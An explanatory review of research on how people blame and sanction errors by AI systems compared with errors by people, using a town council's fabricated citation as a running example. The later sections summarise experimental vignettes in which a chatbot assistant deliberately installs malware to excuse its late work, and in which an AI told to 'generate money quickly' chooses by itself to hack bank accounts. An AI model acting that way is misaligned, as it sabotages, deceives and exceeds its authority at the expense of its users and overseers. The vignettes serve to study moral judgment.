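# Blame and Sanctions for Errors Made by AI and by People

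## What it means to compare blame for the same error

Researchers ask whether people judge and punish a mistake differently when an artificial intelligence (AI) system made it, or helped someone make it, than when a person made it unaided. Psychologists study this question using invented cases, but it also arises in real cases handled by judges, hospitals and accident investigators. The answer matters to anyone who works with AI, because deciding whether to disclose its use depends partly on what will happen if the work turns out to be wrong.

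Suppose a town council commissions a report on whether to close its swimming pool. The report cites a study which found that closures elsewhere did not harm residents' health. The council closes the pool, learns that nobody ever carried out the study, and spends a large sum on reopening. The same false citation could have entered the report in different ways. A consultant may have failed to find a suitable study and made one up. The consultant may instead have asked a chatbot for sources and pasted in the answer without checking it. Or the council may have bought an AI system that writes and posts such reports with nobody reading them first, and the system generated the citation.

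### Blame and its neighbours

Causal responsibility concerns who or what brought an event about. The AI system caused the false reference much as a storm causes a flood, and no criticism follows from that alone. Wrongness is a judgment of an act, such as making up a study, while blame is a judgment that an agent, here the consultant, is at fault for what happened. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) separate the two partly by the grounds each requires. People can call an act "just wrong" without giving reasons, but someone who blames a person has to be able to give them, for instance that the person meant the harm or could have prevented it.

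Philosophers often use "blame" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) treats it as a response to something bad in a person or their conduct, and counts resentment and sanctions among the possible responses. Separating the judgment from the reaction is more useful when AI is involved, because people may judge one party to be at fault and direct their reaction at another. A sanction is a penalty imposed by a body with authority, such as a court fine, a suspension or a withdrawn permit. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Loss of trust is a lowered expectation of someone's future work.

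Any of these can rise while another falls. If a clerk spots the false reference before the council votes, the consultant who made it up has done something just as wrong, but people will probably blame the consultant less. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgments of wrongness rest mainly on the agent's mental states, whereas blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. Few people would say a careless consultant did something gravely wrong by pasting in an unchecked line, yet blame can be heavy once the council has lost its money. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review later experiments on this effect of outcomes and report two causes: people infer more carelessness from a worse result, and they also want stiffer penalties for it at the same level of perceived carelessness.

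Liability differs most from blame. The consultant's firm may owe the council compensation even if no manager knew about the reference. Under strict liability, a party pays without any proof of fault. Kupfer and colleagues list dangerous activities and defective products among the cases where courts apply it, often on the ground that the burden should fall on whoever can best avoid the risk. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Residents may blame the AI system itself, but no court can make it pay because it is not a legal person.

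Trust can fall without blame. The council may stop using the AI system after one false reference, as it would replace a faulty boiler, without thinking the system at fault. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people judge wrongdoers partly to choose whom to work with and partly to deter harm. Intentions help people choose a partner, but punishing bad outcomes can be enough to deter harm. A consultant who made an honest mistake might therefore be fined but keep the client.

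### Two comparisons

In the machine-alone comparison, the act and its outcome stay the same, but the actor is an AI system in one version and a person in the other. In the pool example, these are the automatic report-writer and a human author. The comparison shows whether people hold machines to a different standard, which a council would want to know before letting software publish in its name.

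The AI-assisted comparison is between two people who made the same error, only one of whom used AI, such as the consultant with the chatbot and a consultant without one. It shows whether using AI leaves a person better or worse off after something goes wrong, so it is the comparison that matters for disclosure.

Blame for an AI is easily confused with blame for a person who uses one. If residents blame the automatic report-writer less than they would blame a human author, it doesn't follow that they would also be lenient toward the consultant who used a chatbot. They may think that a machine cannot answer for itself and that the consultant, who can, should have checked. An experiment with no human user in its story cannot detect that reaction.

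Comparing a person who used AI with one who did not also requires care in choosing the second person. A consultant who used a chatbot could be compared with one who looked up every source by hand and slipped once, or with one who trusted a junior colleague's notes. The chatbot user differs from the first consultant in both tool and effort, but from the second mainly in where the bad information came from, so the second comparison is much closer to a test of the effect of AI itself.

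### The path model of blame

In their path model, Malle and colleagues propose that people judge blame by working through a series of questions. The model shows where putting an AI in a person's place could change the judgment.

Blame begins when an observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as a report citing a study that does not exist. The error is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

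The observer then asks whether an agent caused the event. If no agent did, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. The norm must also apply to the agent because of its role or identity, and the agent must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people excuse infants. This is the first point at which an AI could change the verdict. Someone who doubts that software can grasp a norm may stop here, or look for a human earlier in the chain of events, such as the official who let the system post its reports unread. The chatbot does little to help the consultant at this step, because in the model even a modest causal share is enough for the observer to move on to the next question.

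One question in judging blame is whether the agent acted intentionally. Malle and colleagues break the everyday idea of acting intentionally into desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. An observer might accept that an AI system has something like beliefs but deny that it wants anything. What the observer considers next depends on whether they judge the act intentional.

If the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers its reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, can remove most of the blame, and selfish ones add to it. People may find different reasons acceptable from a machine. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, cites experiments with moral dilemmas in which people accepted different justifications for human and machine agents. Blame varied with these justifications, but opinions about what the agent ought to do did not.

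If the agent did not intend the event, the observer asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and whether it could have foreseen and stopped it. Replacing a person with an AI could lower blame, because observers may doubt that software has duties, or raise it, because they may assume that software can check any reference in a second. The consultant who used the chatbot has a duty that comes with the job and could have looked up a title in a minute. Malle and colleagues add that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care, so the excuse "I didn't know chatbots did that" should weaken as more people learn that they do.

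New information can also change an observer's earlier assessment and move the judgment to the other path, according to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which restates the model. An email showing that the consultant knew the study was fictitious would have this effect.

Malle reports that people usually look for information in the order the model describes, and that they need only about two and a half seconds to update their blame when they learn a new fact. Nguyen and colleagues turned the model's steps into yes-or-no questions and asked 199 American mock jurors, study participants who decide fault in invented cases, to answer them about accidental harms involving generative AI. When the answers ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% when the researchers shuffled each juror's shares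 at random. When the answers ranked two parties equally, the jurors gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for shuffled shares. The model is therefore fairly good at predicting who gets more blame, but rather poor at predicting how much.

Some psychologists think the path model has the order wrong. On Mark Alicke's account, which Malle discusses, people react to the bad event first and then interpret cause and intention to fit that reaction. Malle replies that the evidence for this is mostly indirect and that the effects of outcomes are weak. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, takes a middle position in which blame and causal judgment influence each other. If the path model is right, the word "chatbot" should change blame only by changing what people believe about cause, intention, duty and capacity.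 If Alicke is right, someone who already dislikes chatbots may see the consultant who used one as more careless than a consultant who took equal care without one.

### Why "the same error" is hard to hold constant

A hallucinated citation is a reference or quotation that an AI system made up or attached to the wrong source. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a citation with the title and venue of a real publication, but whose listed authors were all prominent scholars who had not written it. These errors are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated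 reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

A person who cites a nonexistent study has usually lied if they made up its details themselves, but may have believed the study was real if an AI made it up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million scientific references, used the rate of untraceable references before chatbots as a baseline for ordinary mistakes, and attributed the excess to AI. The excess was spread thinly across papers. Among journal articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, the share with a few untraceable references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more untraceable rose by 0.018 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues think it plausible that authors adopt some of an AI's suggestions without fully checking them.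 That looks more like carelessness than a plan to deceive, though we can't tell from a reference list what its author believed, and a person who cites a study without opening it still deserves some blame.

The path model classes lying as intentional and careless copying as unintentional. Criminal courts make a similar distinction, and according to Kupfer and colleagues they punish intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness, and recklessness more than negligence. If the consultant who made up the study gets a heavier penalty than the consultant who trusted a chatbot, the gap may just be the usual one between lying and carelessness, and have nothing to do with AI. Judges have to make the same distinction whenever a lawyer files a false citation.

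A better human counterpart predates chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" that other publications had cited nearly 400 times, although neither the article nor its journal existed. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs, as Gizmodo reported, and it spread through sloppy writing and quality control. Researchers who reproduced it passed on a falsehood, just as the consultant with the chatbot did. A fair comparison of AI-assisted and human errors would match those researchers with the consultant, and a person who invents a study with a person who tells a chatbot to invent one.

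The machine-alone comparison has a similar problem. The AI system did invent the reference, but saying that it lied assumes it intended to deceive, which is one of the things in dispute. People rarely produce a detailed, plausible falsehood without intending to deceive. The closest human equivalent is perhaps a bad memory.

### What a vignette experiment can show

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by writing the error themselves in a vignette experiment, where people judge short written cases that differ in one detail. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and applies a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot equipped with AI. The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether a dry season turned it into serious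 harm, giving twelve versions. The researchers recruited 614 people online and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Because each person read one version chosen at random, a clear difference between the robot's ratings and the employee's must come from the change of agent.

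That is the machine-alone comparison, with the error held as constant as possible. An AI-assisted vignette would keep the same person and mistake, changing only whether the person had used AI.

Swapping the agent in a story may still change more than the experimenter intends. Malle warns that participants infer mental states that the story doesn't mention and the experimenter didn't mean to suggest, so a reader may take "Jarvis knows this" differently when Jarvis is a robot. Stuart and Kneer allowed for this by also asking whether Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks) or merely had the information. Kupfer and colleagues expect mental states to matter less outside the laboratory because they are harder to infer there.

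Ratings are also a poor guide to how much people will punish. In one money game that Malle describes, about 40% of people who were not affected said they would later punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly, and far fewer did so when they could avoid it. Official sanctions differ again, because a disciplinary panel hears the consultant's explanation, considers past conduct, follows rules about penalties and never learns of unreported errors. A vignette can show whether mentioning AI makes people's judgments harsher or more lenient, other things being equal, but not how large the fine will be. Estimating the fine requires records of real cases, where AI use was not randomly assigned and the cases differ in many other ways.

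## Blame for an AI acting alone and for a person acting alone

Researchers who put a machine in a person's place in the same story disagree about which gets more blame. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that people tend to blame an AI system more than they would a person for causing harm. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that people find a person more blameworthy than an AI for the same harmful act. Some experiments support each conclusion. Some experimenters asked about blame and others about wrongness or approval, and their stories range from a runaway trolley to a robot mascot that boos its own school's team.

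### Harsher judgments of machines

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) covers the widest range of scenarios. It reports dozens of comparisons with 5,904 people in the United States, each randomly assigned to read about either a machine or a person, with 150 to 200 readers per version. In one scenario an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert fails to reach a coastal town (César Hidalgo, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Scientific American). Readers forgave machines less than people for accidents, especially when someone was physically harmed, and for taking risks that failed.

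Readers judged people more harshly than machines for plagiarism, the misuse of a national flag, and biased decisions about hiring, admissions and promotion. In the stories about surveillance, they objected more to a machine than to a person monitoring school attendance, more to a person than to a machine watching an airport terminal, and equally to either in a shopping mall. Hidalgo and his co-authors used the ratings mainly to explain how morally wrong an act seems, not how much blame the agent deserves.

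In the first experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 undergraduates in China read about a runaway trolley heading for five people. Either a railway worker or an AI program could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. On a 100-point scale, the students gave the AI 44 points of blame and the worker 32, whether or not the agent diverted the trolley. With the other factors set aside, the type of agent accounted for about 5% of the variation in blame (partial eta squared = 0.052). The students did not rate the AI's choice as more wrong than the worker's, so the extra blame was for the agent rather than the act.

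The gap disappeared in a second experiment, in which 194 students read about the footbridge dilemma. In this dilemma, the only way to save the five people is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Students gave more blame for pushing (53 points) than for standing by (38), and it made no difference whether a person or an AI made the choice. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the footbridge dilemma provokes a strong emotional reaction to the push itself, while the trolley dilemma leaves people calm enough to ask whether an AI should make such a decision at all.

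A third experiment, in which 236 students read both dilemmas, weakened the trolley result. The AI received about 44 points for the trolley and the worker about 41, and the difference between the two dilemmas fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). The evidence for extra blame therefore comes mostly from the first experiment. A dilemma is also an odd model for an error, since someone dies whatever the agent does and nobody has made a mistake.

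More recent work on medical decisions finds the same mixture. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 people, mostly about unconscious patients. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did, even when the AI only recommended it. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and also in cases of active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection given at the patient's demand. This supports Hidalgo's finding that people can be harder on machines when lives are at stake, but a patient also dies in active euthanasia, so physical harm alone is not enough to produce the gap. The experiments measured approval, and someone can disapprove of letting a machine decide without thinking the machine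 is at fault.

### Less blame for machines

Daniel Shank and his co-authors have mostly found the reverse. Their research began with real incidents, such as passport software that registered Asian applicants' open eyes as closed. In 2018, Shank and DeSanti showed people seven such incidents, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022). People saw moral violations in them and judged the AI moderately aware of the outcome and moderately responsible for it.

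*How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) compared wrongs by AI systems, which people had reported from their own lives, with nearly identical versions in which a human was the culprit. Participants judged the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. A second study gave the same result, and seeing both versions rather than one made no significant difference. In their own words, participants often described the AI as programmed and so incapable of intending what it did. They saw the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an honest mistake.

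Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, measured the gap more closely, using short scenes for each of six kinds of wrong: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In one scene, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In others, a robot referee makes bad calls that help its favourite team, and a robot in a morgue leaves its spare battery charging on a corpse. In the matching versions, a person does the same thing.

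In their second study, 281 people each read six scenes, with either all human or all artificial culprits. On a five-point scale, participants blamed the people at 3.88 on average and the machines at 2.34. Their ratings of how wrong the acts were differed far less, at 3.56 for people and 3.41 for machines. The path model would predict this pattern if participants doubted that a machine can mean harm or prevent it, and they did. They called 82% of the human acts intentional but only 44% of the machines' acts, and on a four-point scale they rated a person's ability to change the outcome at 3.60 and a machine's at 2.01.

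Maninger and Shank then compared machines and people whom readers had rated alike on ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness. The gap in blame almost disappeared (standardised coefficient −0.07, where zero means no difference). Machines received slightly more blame than people for unfairness and slightly less for betrayal, with no reliable difference for the other four kinds of wrong. This suggests that the main reason people blame machines less is that they hold different beliefs about machines than about people.

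That inference has a weakness. Participants rated blame before answering the questions about ability and intention, so they may have been justifying a verdict they had already reached, as Mark Alicke's account of blame would suggest. The scenes are also unlike most errors. Nobody is seriously injured, and most involve insults, cheating or disrespect, which people rarely commit by accident.

Intention may explain why the result for unfairness seems to clash with Hidalgo's finding that people judge humans more harshly for biased decisions. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute most of their result to the greater intention that readers saw in the human, and Maninger and Shank's comparison removes that difference. People may suspect a biased manager of prejudice but a biased program only of having bad data. If they thought both had acted on purpose, they might judge the program more harshly.

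### Little or no difference

In the experiment about Jarvis and the polluting fertiliser, Stuart and Kneer found that readers judged the act equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Blame was also nearly equal across the three, and almost identical for the company and the employee. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4%.

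The small remaining difference depended on the outcome. When the pollution made many people ill, readers blamed the robot clearly less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, although bad outcomes usually increase blame. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that serious harm leads people to look for a human who can answer for it, while a near miss does not.

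There is reason to doubt how reliable that effect is. In a 2021 follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people a similar story, and whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much they blamed the robot. Kneer and Stuart asked separately about the farming company that owned the robot, so participants who wanted to blame a human organisation could do so.

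Newer work supports the finding that people blame humans and machines almost equally. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, and one might break a norm while the other followed it. Participants put more blame on the one that broke the norm, and the size of that effect did not depend on whether the human or the machine had broken it. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold a machine to human standards once they see it as acting by itself.

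Because the human and the machine appeared in the same scene, this was not quite a comparison between a machine alone and a person alone. People who rate two parties side by side may feel bound to treat them consistently. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) raises the related possibility that when a questionnaire offers only one party to blame, people pile blame on that party. Wilson and colleagues found that seeing the other version changed little, which is some reassurance, though their participants compared two stories rather than two parties to one event.

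### Intentions for people, outcomes for machines

Hidalgo and colleagues explain their results with the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical model, how wrong people judge a person's act to be depends on perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention, while for a machine's act it depends almost entirely on harm.

Suppose readers score harm and intention from 0 to 10. An accident that does grave damage might score 8 for harm and 0 for intention. The product is zero, so people largely excuse a person who causes the accident, but they still blame a machine based on the harm score of 8. If a manager rejects an applicant out of prejudice, the harm might score only 4 but the intention 9, and the product of 36 means heavy blame. A program that makes the same rejection is judged on the harm alone. The model thus accounts for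 why people judge machines more harshly for accidents and humans more harshly for discrimination.

The fertiliser experiment is evidence against the claim that intention hardly matters for machines. Readers judged the robot's act much more wrong if it knew about the pollution, and knowledge mattered about as much for the robot as for the employee. The outcome, which should matter most for a machine if the claim is right, explained less than 2% of the variation in wrongness. In Maninger and Shank's results, too, seeing an act as intentional raised blame for machines about as much as for people.

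The conflict may come partly from how each team studied harm. In the fertiliser story, the act was the same in both seasons, and a reader could think it dangerous even when rain happened to prevent any illness. Hidalgo's model uses the harm that readers perceived across many different acts. People might well judge a machine by how dangerous its behaviour seems and hardly at all by luck.

A second principle in the same book is better supported. Hidalgo and colleagues found that readers attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a person, but a moderate amount to a machine. Wilson and colleagues' participants likewise described human culprits as either fully responsible or simply mistaken. This would explain why the difference in blame between people and machines reverses so readily. People excuse a person more than a machine when an act looks accidental, and condemn a person more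 when it looks deliberate.

### Expecting machines not to err

Another possible reason for harsh judgments of AI, which *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) suggests, is that people expect machines to be reliable and so resent their mistakes more. On the path model, this expectation would raise blame because people would think the machine could have prevented the error.

The evidence for this is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. Maninger and Shank's readers thought the machines much less able than people to change what happened. In Laakasuo and colleagues' medical experiments, people disapproved of the AI doctor partly because they thought it incompetent and partly because it could not explain its decisions well. Their harsh judgments went with low expectations of the machine.

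High expectations may matter more for trust than for blame. Hidalgo and colleagues cite research in which people lost trust in an algorithm more easily than in a person after seeing a mistake, even when the algorithm was more accurate overall.

People may also expect machines to follow different rules. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that people blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one to save them, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice. Malle had found this asymmetry before. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 200 people, the difference was in the same direction but small and not significant. It was stronger when the person on the track was a relative of the one who pulled the lever. Zhang and colleagues did not find the asymmetry in their first trolley experiment. If people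 do expect machines to sacrifice one person to save more, that expectation is too weak or too dependent on the scenario to predict blame reliably.

### Machines that seem to have a mind

People also blame an AI more when they think it has more of a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 180 people read about wrongs based on real events, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI about 8% on average, and people who thought it could plan or feel assigned it more.

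Joo then varied how much an AI seemed to have a mind. In a study with 163 people, some read about an AI that decided the order of vaccination for medical workers and was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read about an unnamed program that made the same decision. The personal details raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. In a last study with 101 people, a name, a hobby and a claim that the AI could make intentional decisions raised its share of responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2%, a fairly small effect (0.35 standard deviations) that is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Participants still blamed the company behind the AI far more than the AI itself.

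Kneer and Stuart's follow-up shows the same tendency with a larger effect. They described three versions of the farm robot, each of which used the fertiliser despite a known 20% risk of pollution:

- a basic robot, with no concept of pollution or human health and no ability to reason about what people think
- a more capable robot, with those concepts and that ability
- a robot that also had states resembling emotions, for example "distress" when its battery ran low

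Readers blamed the basic robot much less than the other two, and the robot's abilities accounted for about 13% of the variation in blame. Adding emotions made no further difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame an AI once it seems to understand other minds. This may be right, but the more capable robot also understood pollution and health, and someone who doesn't know what pollution is can hardly be reckless about it. The result for emotions also conflicts with Joo's first study, in which the belief that an AI could feel predicted responsibility more strongly than the belief that it could plan.

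Neither Joo nor Kneer and Stuart included a human wrongdoer, so their studies cannot show directly that a seemingly mindful AI is blamed as much as a person. But they help explain why other experiments disagree. Stuart and Kneer introduced Jarvis as a robot "who can take his own decisions", and readers credited it with as much knowledge as the employee. The gap in blame was small. Maninger and Shank used kiosks, websites and home devices, and readers saw much less intention in these than in people. The gap in blame was wide. Appearance and behavior also affect blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes earlier research in which a human-like robot received more blame for a failed task than a machine-like one, and a robot that behaved autonomously received more blame or credit than one that did not.

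Wording alone can have some of this effect. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) found that people with little experience of AI saw it as more human when a text described it as an agent. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and many people have since had long conversations with AI systems. They may now see more of a mind in AI than Joo's participants did, or less if they have watched it fail.

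### When one AI's wrong counts against the others

A person's misconduct can lower the standing of others who resemble them, an effect psychologists call moral spillover. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people held a criminal's biological relatives partly responsible for the crime. In two preregistered experiments, they tested whether one AI's wrongdoing similarly affects how people judge other AIs.

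In the first, 720 people read about a workplace assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its colleagues were scolded as a result. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal against instructions. The sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and the rating for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly.

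The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's sabotage raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while the human's sabotage barely changed the rating of humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how varied humans are. This is plausible, but they changed several things between the experiments and did not test the explanation directly.

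The title of Manoli and colleagues' paper refers to a double standard, but participants did not judge the individual AI more harshly than the individual person. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot suffered more in the first experiment, but in the averages they report, the human assistant scored higher for expected immorality after the sabotage, at 5.30 against the chatbot's 4.53. The human also scored higher in the second experiment. AIs in general started with a better reputation than humans. Even after the sabotage, participants expected less immorality from AIs in general than from humans in general without it.

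Spillover therefore differs from blame. It concerns what people expect from others of the same kind, so it is closer to a loss of trust. It can happen without bad intentions, and even when people blame the AI less than they would blame a person. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and co-authors, with over 3,000 participants, in which mistakes by an AI in government welfare programmes damaged views of other AIs more than an official's mistakes damaged views of other officials. If one council's automatic report-writer invents a study, residents may become warier of a neighbouring council's system, though nobody there has done anything wrong.

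### What predicts the direction

How deliberate an act would look if a person had done it seems to be the best predictor of whether people blame a person or an AI more for it. They blame the person more when the act suggests a motive, as discrimination, plagiarism, betrayal and insults do. The difference narrows, and can reverse, when the act looks like an accident, because people readily excuse a human for an honest mistake. This pattern fits both Hidalgo's scenarios and Shank's studies, which seem to contradict each other, and it does not depend on whether people judge machines by outcomes alone.

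People are more likely to judge a machine more harshly than a person when an accident causes physical harm. Much of the evidence comes from driverless cars, which people often blame more than human drivers for similar crashes, according to *The Double Standard of Ownership*. Even there, the result varies with the design of the study. Nguyen and colleagues point to an experiment in which participants blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human member when both had erred. The fertiliser experiment is another exception, since readers blamed the robot less even though many people in the story fell ill. The story had an obvious human organisation behind the robot, and readers who can see one may be less inclined to blame only the machine.

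People blame an AI nearly as much as a person if it seems to know what it is doing and to decide for itself, and much less if it seems merely to run its program. Apparent mind is the condition with the best experimental support, because Joo and, separately, Kneer and Stuart varied it directly, whereas the evidence that motive matters comes mainly from comparing different scenarios. This effect implies that the gap in blame will narrow as machines seem to have more of a mind, but not that people will blame machines more than humans.

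The results also depend on whether people are asked about blame or wrongness. Maninger and Shank found a gap in blame ten times as large as the gap in wrongness. Zhang and colleagues' first experiment found a difference in blame, in the opposite direction, but none in wrongness. An opinion poll that asks whether an AI "did something wrong" could find no difference even when people disagree sharply about who is at fault.

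These conditions lead to two predictions about the automatic report-writer in the swimming-pool case. Residents would probably blame the software less than a human author who made up the study, because that author would look like a liar. They might blame the software as much as, or more than, a human author who copied a false reference from someone else's list, particularly if they think it "decided" to cite the study. The experiments have not tested false citations in this form, and the harm in the example is financial, while most accident stories involve injuries.

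## How blame is divided among the AI, its user and the company

Most of the stories in those experiments had a single culprit, but in practice an AI system usually has a user, who gives it a task, and a deployer, the company or public body that puts it into service. If the council confronts its consultant about the false reference, the consultant can say the chatbot made it up, and the council can give residents a similar excuse about its automatic report-writer. Whether "the AI did it" reduces a person's blame depends on who we compare them with. Someone who used an AI may get less blame than the AI itself but more than someone who relied on a colleague.

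How blame is divided also depends on how researchers measure it. Some ask people to divide 100 points among the parties, so any point the AI doesn't get must go to someone else. Others ask people to rate each party separately, which lets them blame everyone heavily or nobody much.

### An AI partner instead of a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people, all set in a bank where teams of two process loan applications. Each team paired a human employee with either a second employee or an AI system. Participants read that an investigation had found the team responsible for an error, but not which member had caused it. They then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

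In one experiment, 602 people judged somebody else's team, made up of an employee and either an AI or a human partner. When the team had falsified customers' financial details and lent them more than they could repay, participants gave the employee about 65 points if the partner was an AI and 51 if the partner was human. When the team had only put the wrong file numbers on applications, which made colleagues work some overtime, the figures were 65 and 54. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

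In other experiments, participants imagined being the employee. They blamed themselves more when their partner was an AI than when it was a human, even though people usually try to shift blame and an AI is an easy target. When the team had approved unaffordable loans, they took about 59 points of blame with an AI partner and 48 with a human one. The gap was smaller in the first experiment, about discriminatory lending (48 points against 41), and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036).

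Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each partner seems to choose what it does. On their account, people see an AI as bound by its instructions and safeguards, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which people held the mechanics less accountable than the executives who had pressured them. Participants did rate the employee as much more autonomous than an AI partner (about 71 points out of 100) but only slightly more autonomous than a human partner (53).

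Perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility in that experiment. Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that working beside an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and they take responsibility to compensate, but participants felt no more threatened by an AI partner than by a human one. The second was that an AI seems to have less of a mind than a person. Participants did think so, but how much mind they saw in their partner did not predict how they divided responsibility.

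The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants divided responsibility before they rated autonomy, which raises the same doubt as the order of questions in Maninger and Shank's study. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not vary the AI's autonomy directly. They suggest that the effect might reverse if a bank gave an AI broad authority, or if strict procedures left the employee little discretion, but they did not test either case.

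The slider makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who thinks that software cannot be responsible for anything has to give the employee all 100 points, even if the employee seems to have done little wrong. The employee's share of the blame can therefore rise while the amount they receive falls. Suppose an error by two human partners attracts 100 units of blame, and one of them takes 51. If the same error attracts only 70 units when the other partner is an AI, the employee's 65% share is about 46 units.

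The comparison also includes only an employee who had a human partner. An employee who processed the loans alone would have had nobody to share the responsibility with. Someone who works with an AI may therefore be blamed more than someone who works with a colleague, but less than someone who works alone.

### When the AI chooses the harmful means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, seem to have found the opposite. In their first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, causing losses in the millions. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the harm.

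In later experiments Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime, and then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. These are the average ratings of blame:

| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
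| The AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

When one party only asked for money and the other chose to hack the bank, the one who chose the crime got more blame, whether that was Brown or the AI. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed Brown more than the AI, even when he was the one obeying. Brown got a blame score of 94 for choosing to hack the bank, while the AI got 74 for the same choice. This fits the experiments in which people blamed a person more than a machine for deliberate wrongs.

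Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the crime, but his own conduct had also changed, since he no longer wanted anyone to break the law. The path model would predict less blame for that reason alone, even if he had given his vague request to a human accomplice. The drop therefore overstates how much an AI's independence protects its user. Brown's blame did not fall further when the AI was made more independent and also set the goal of raising money itself.

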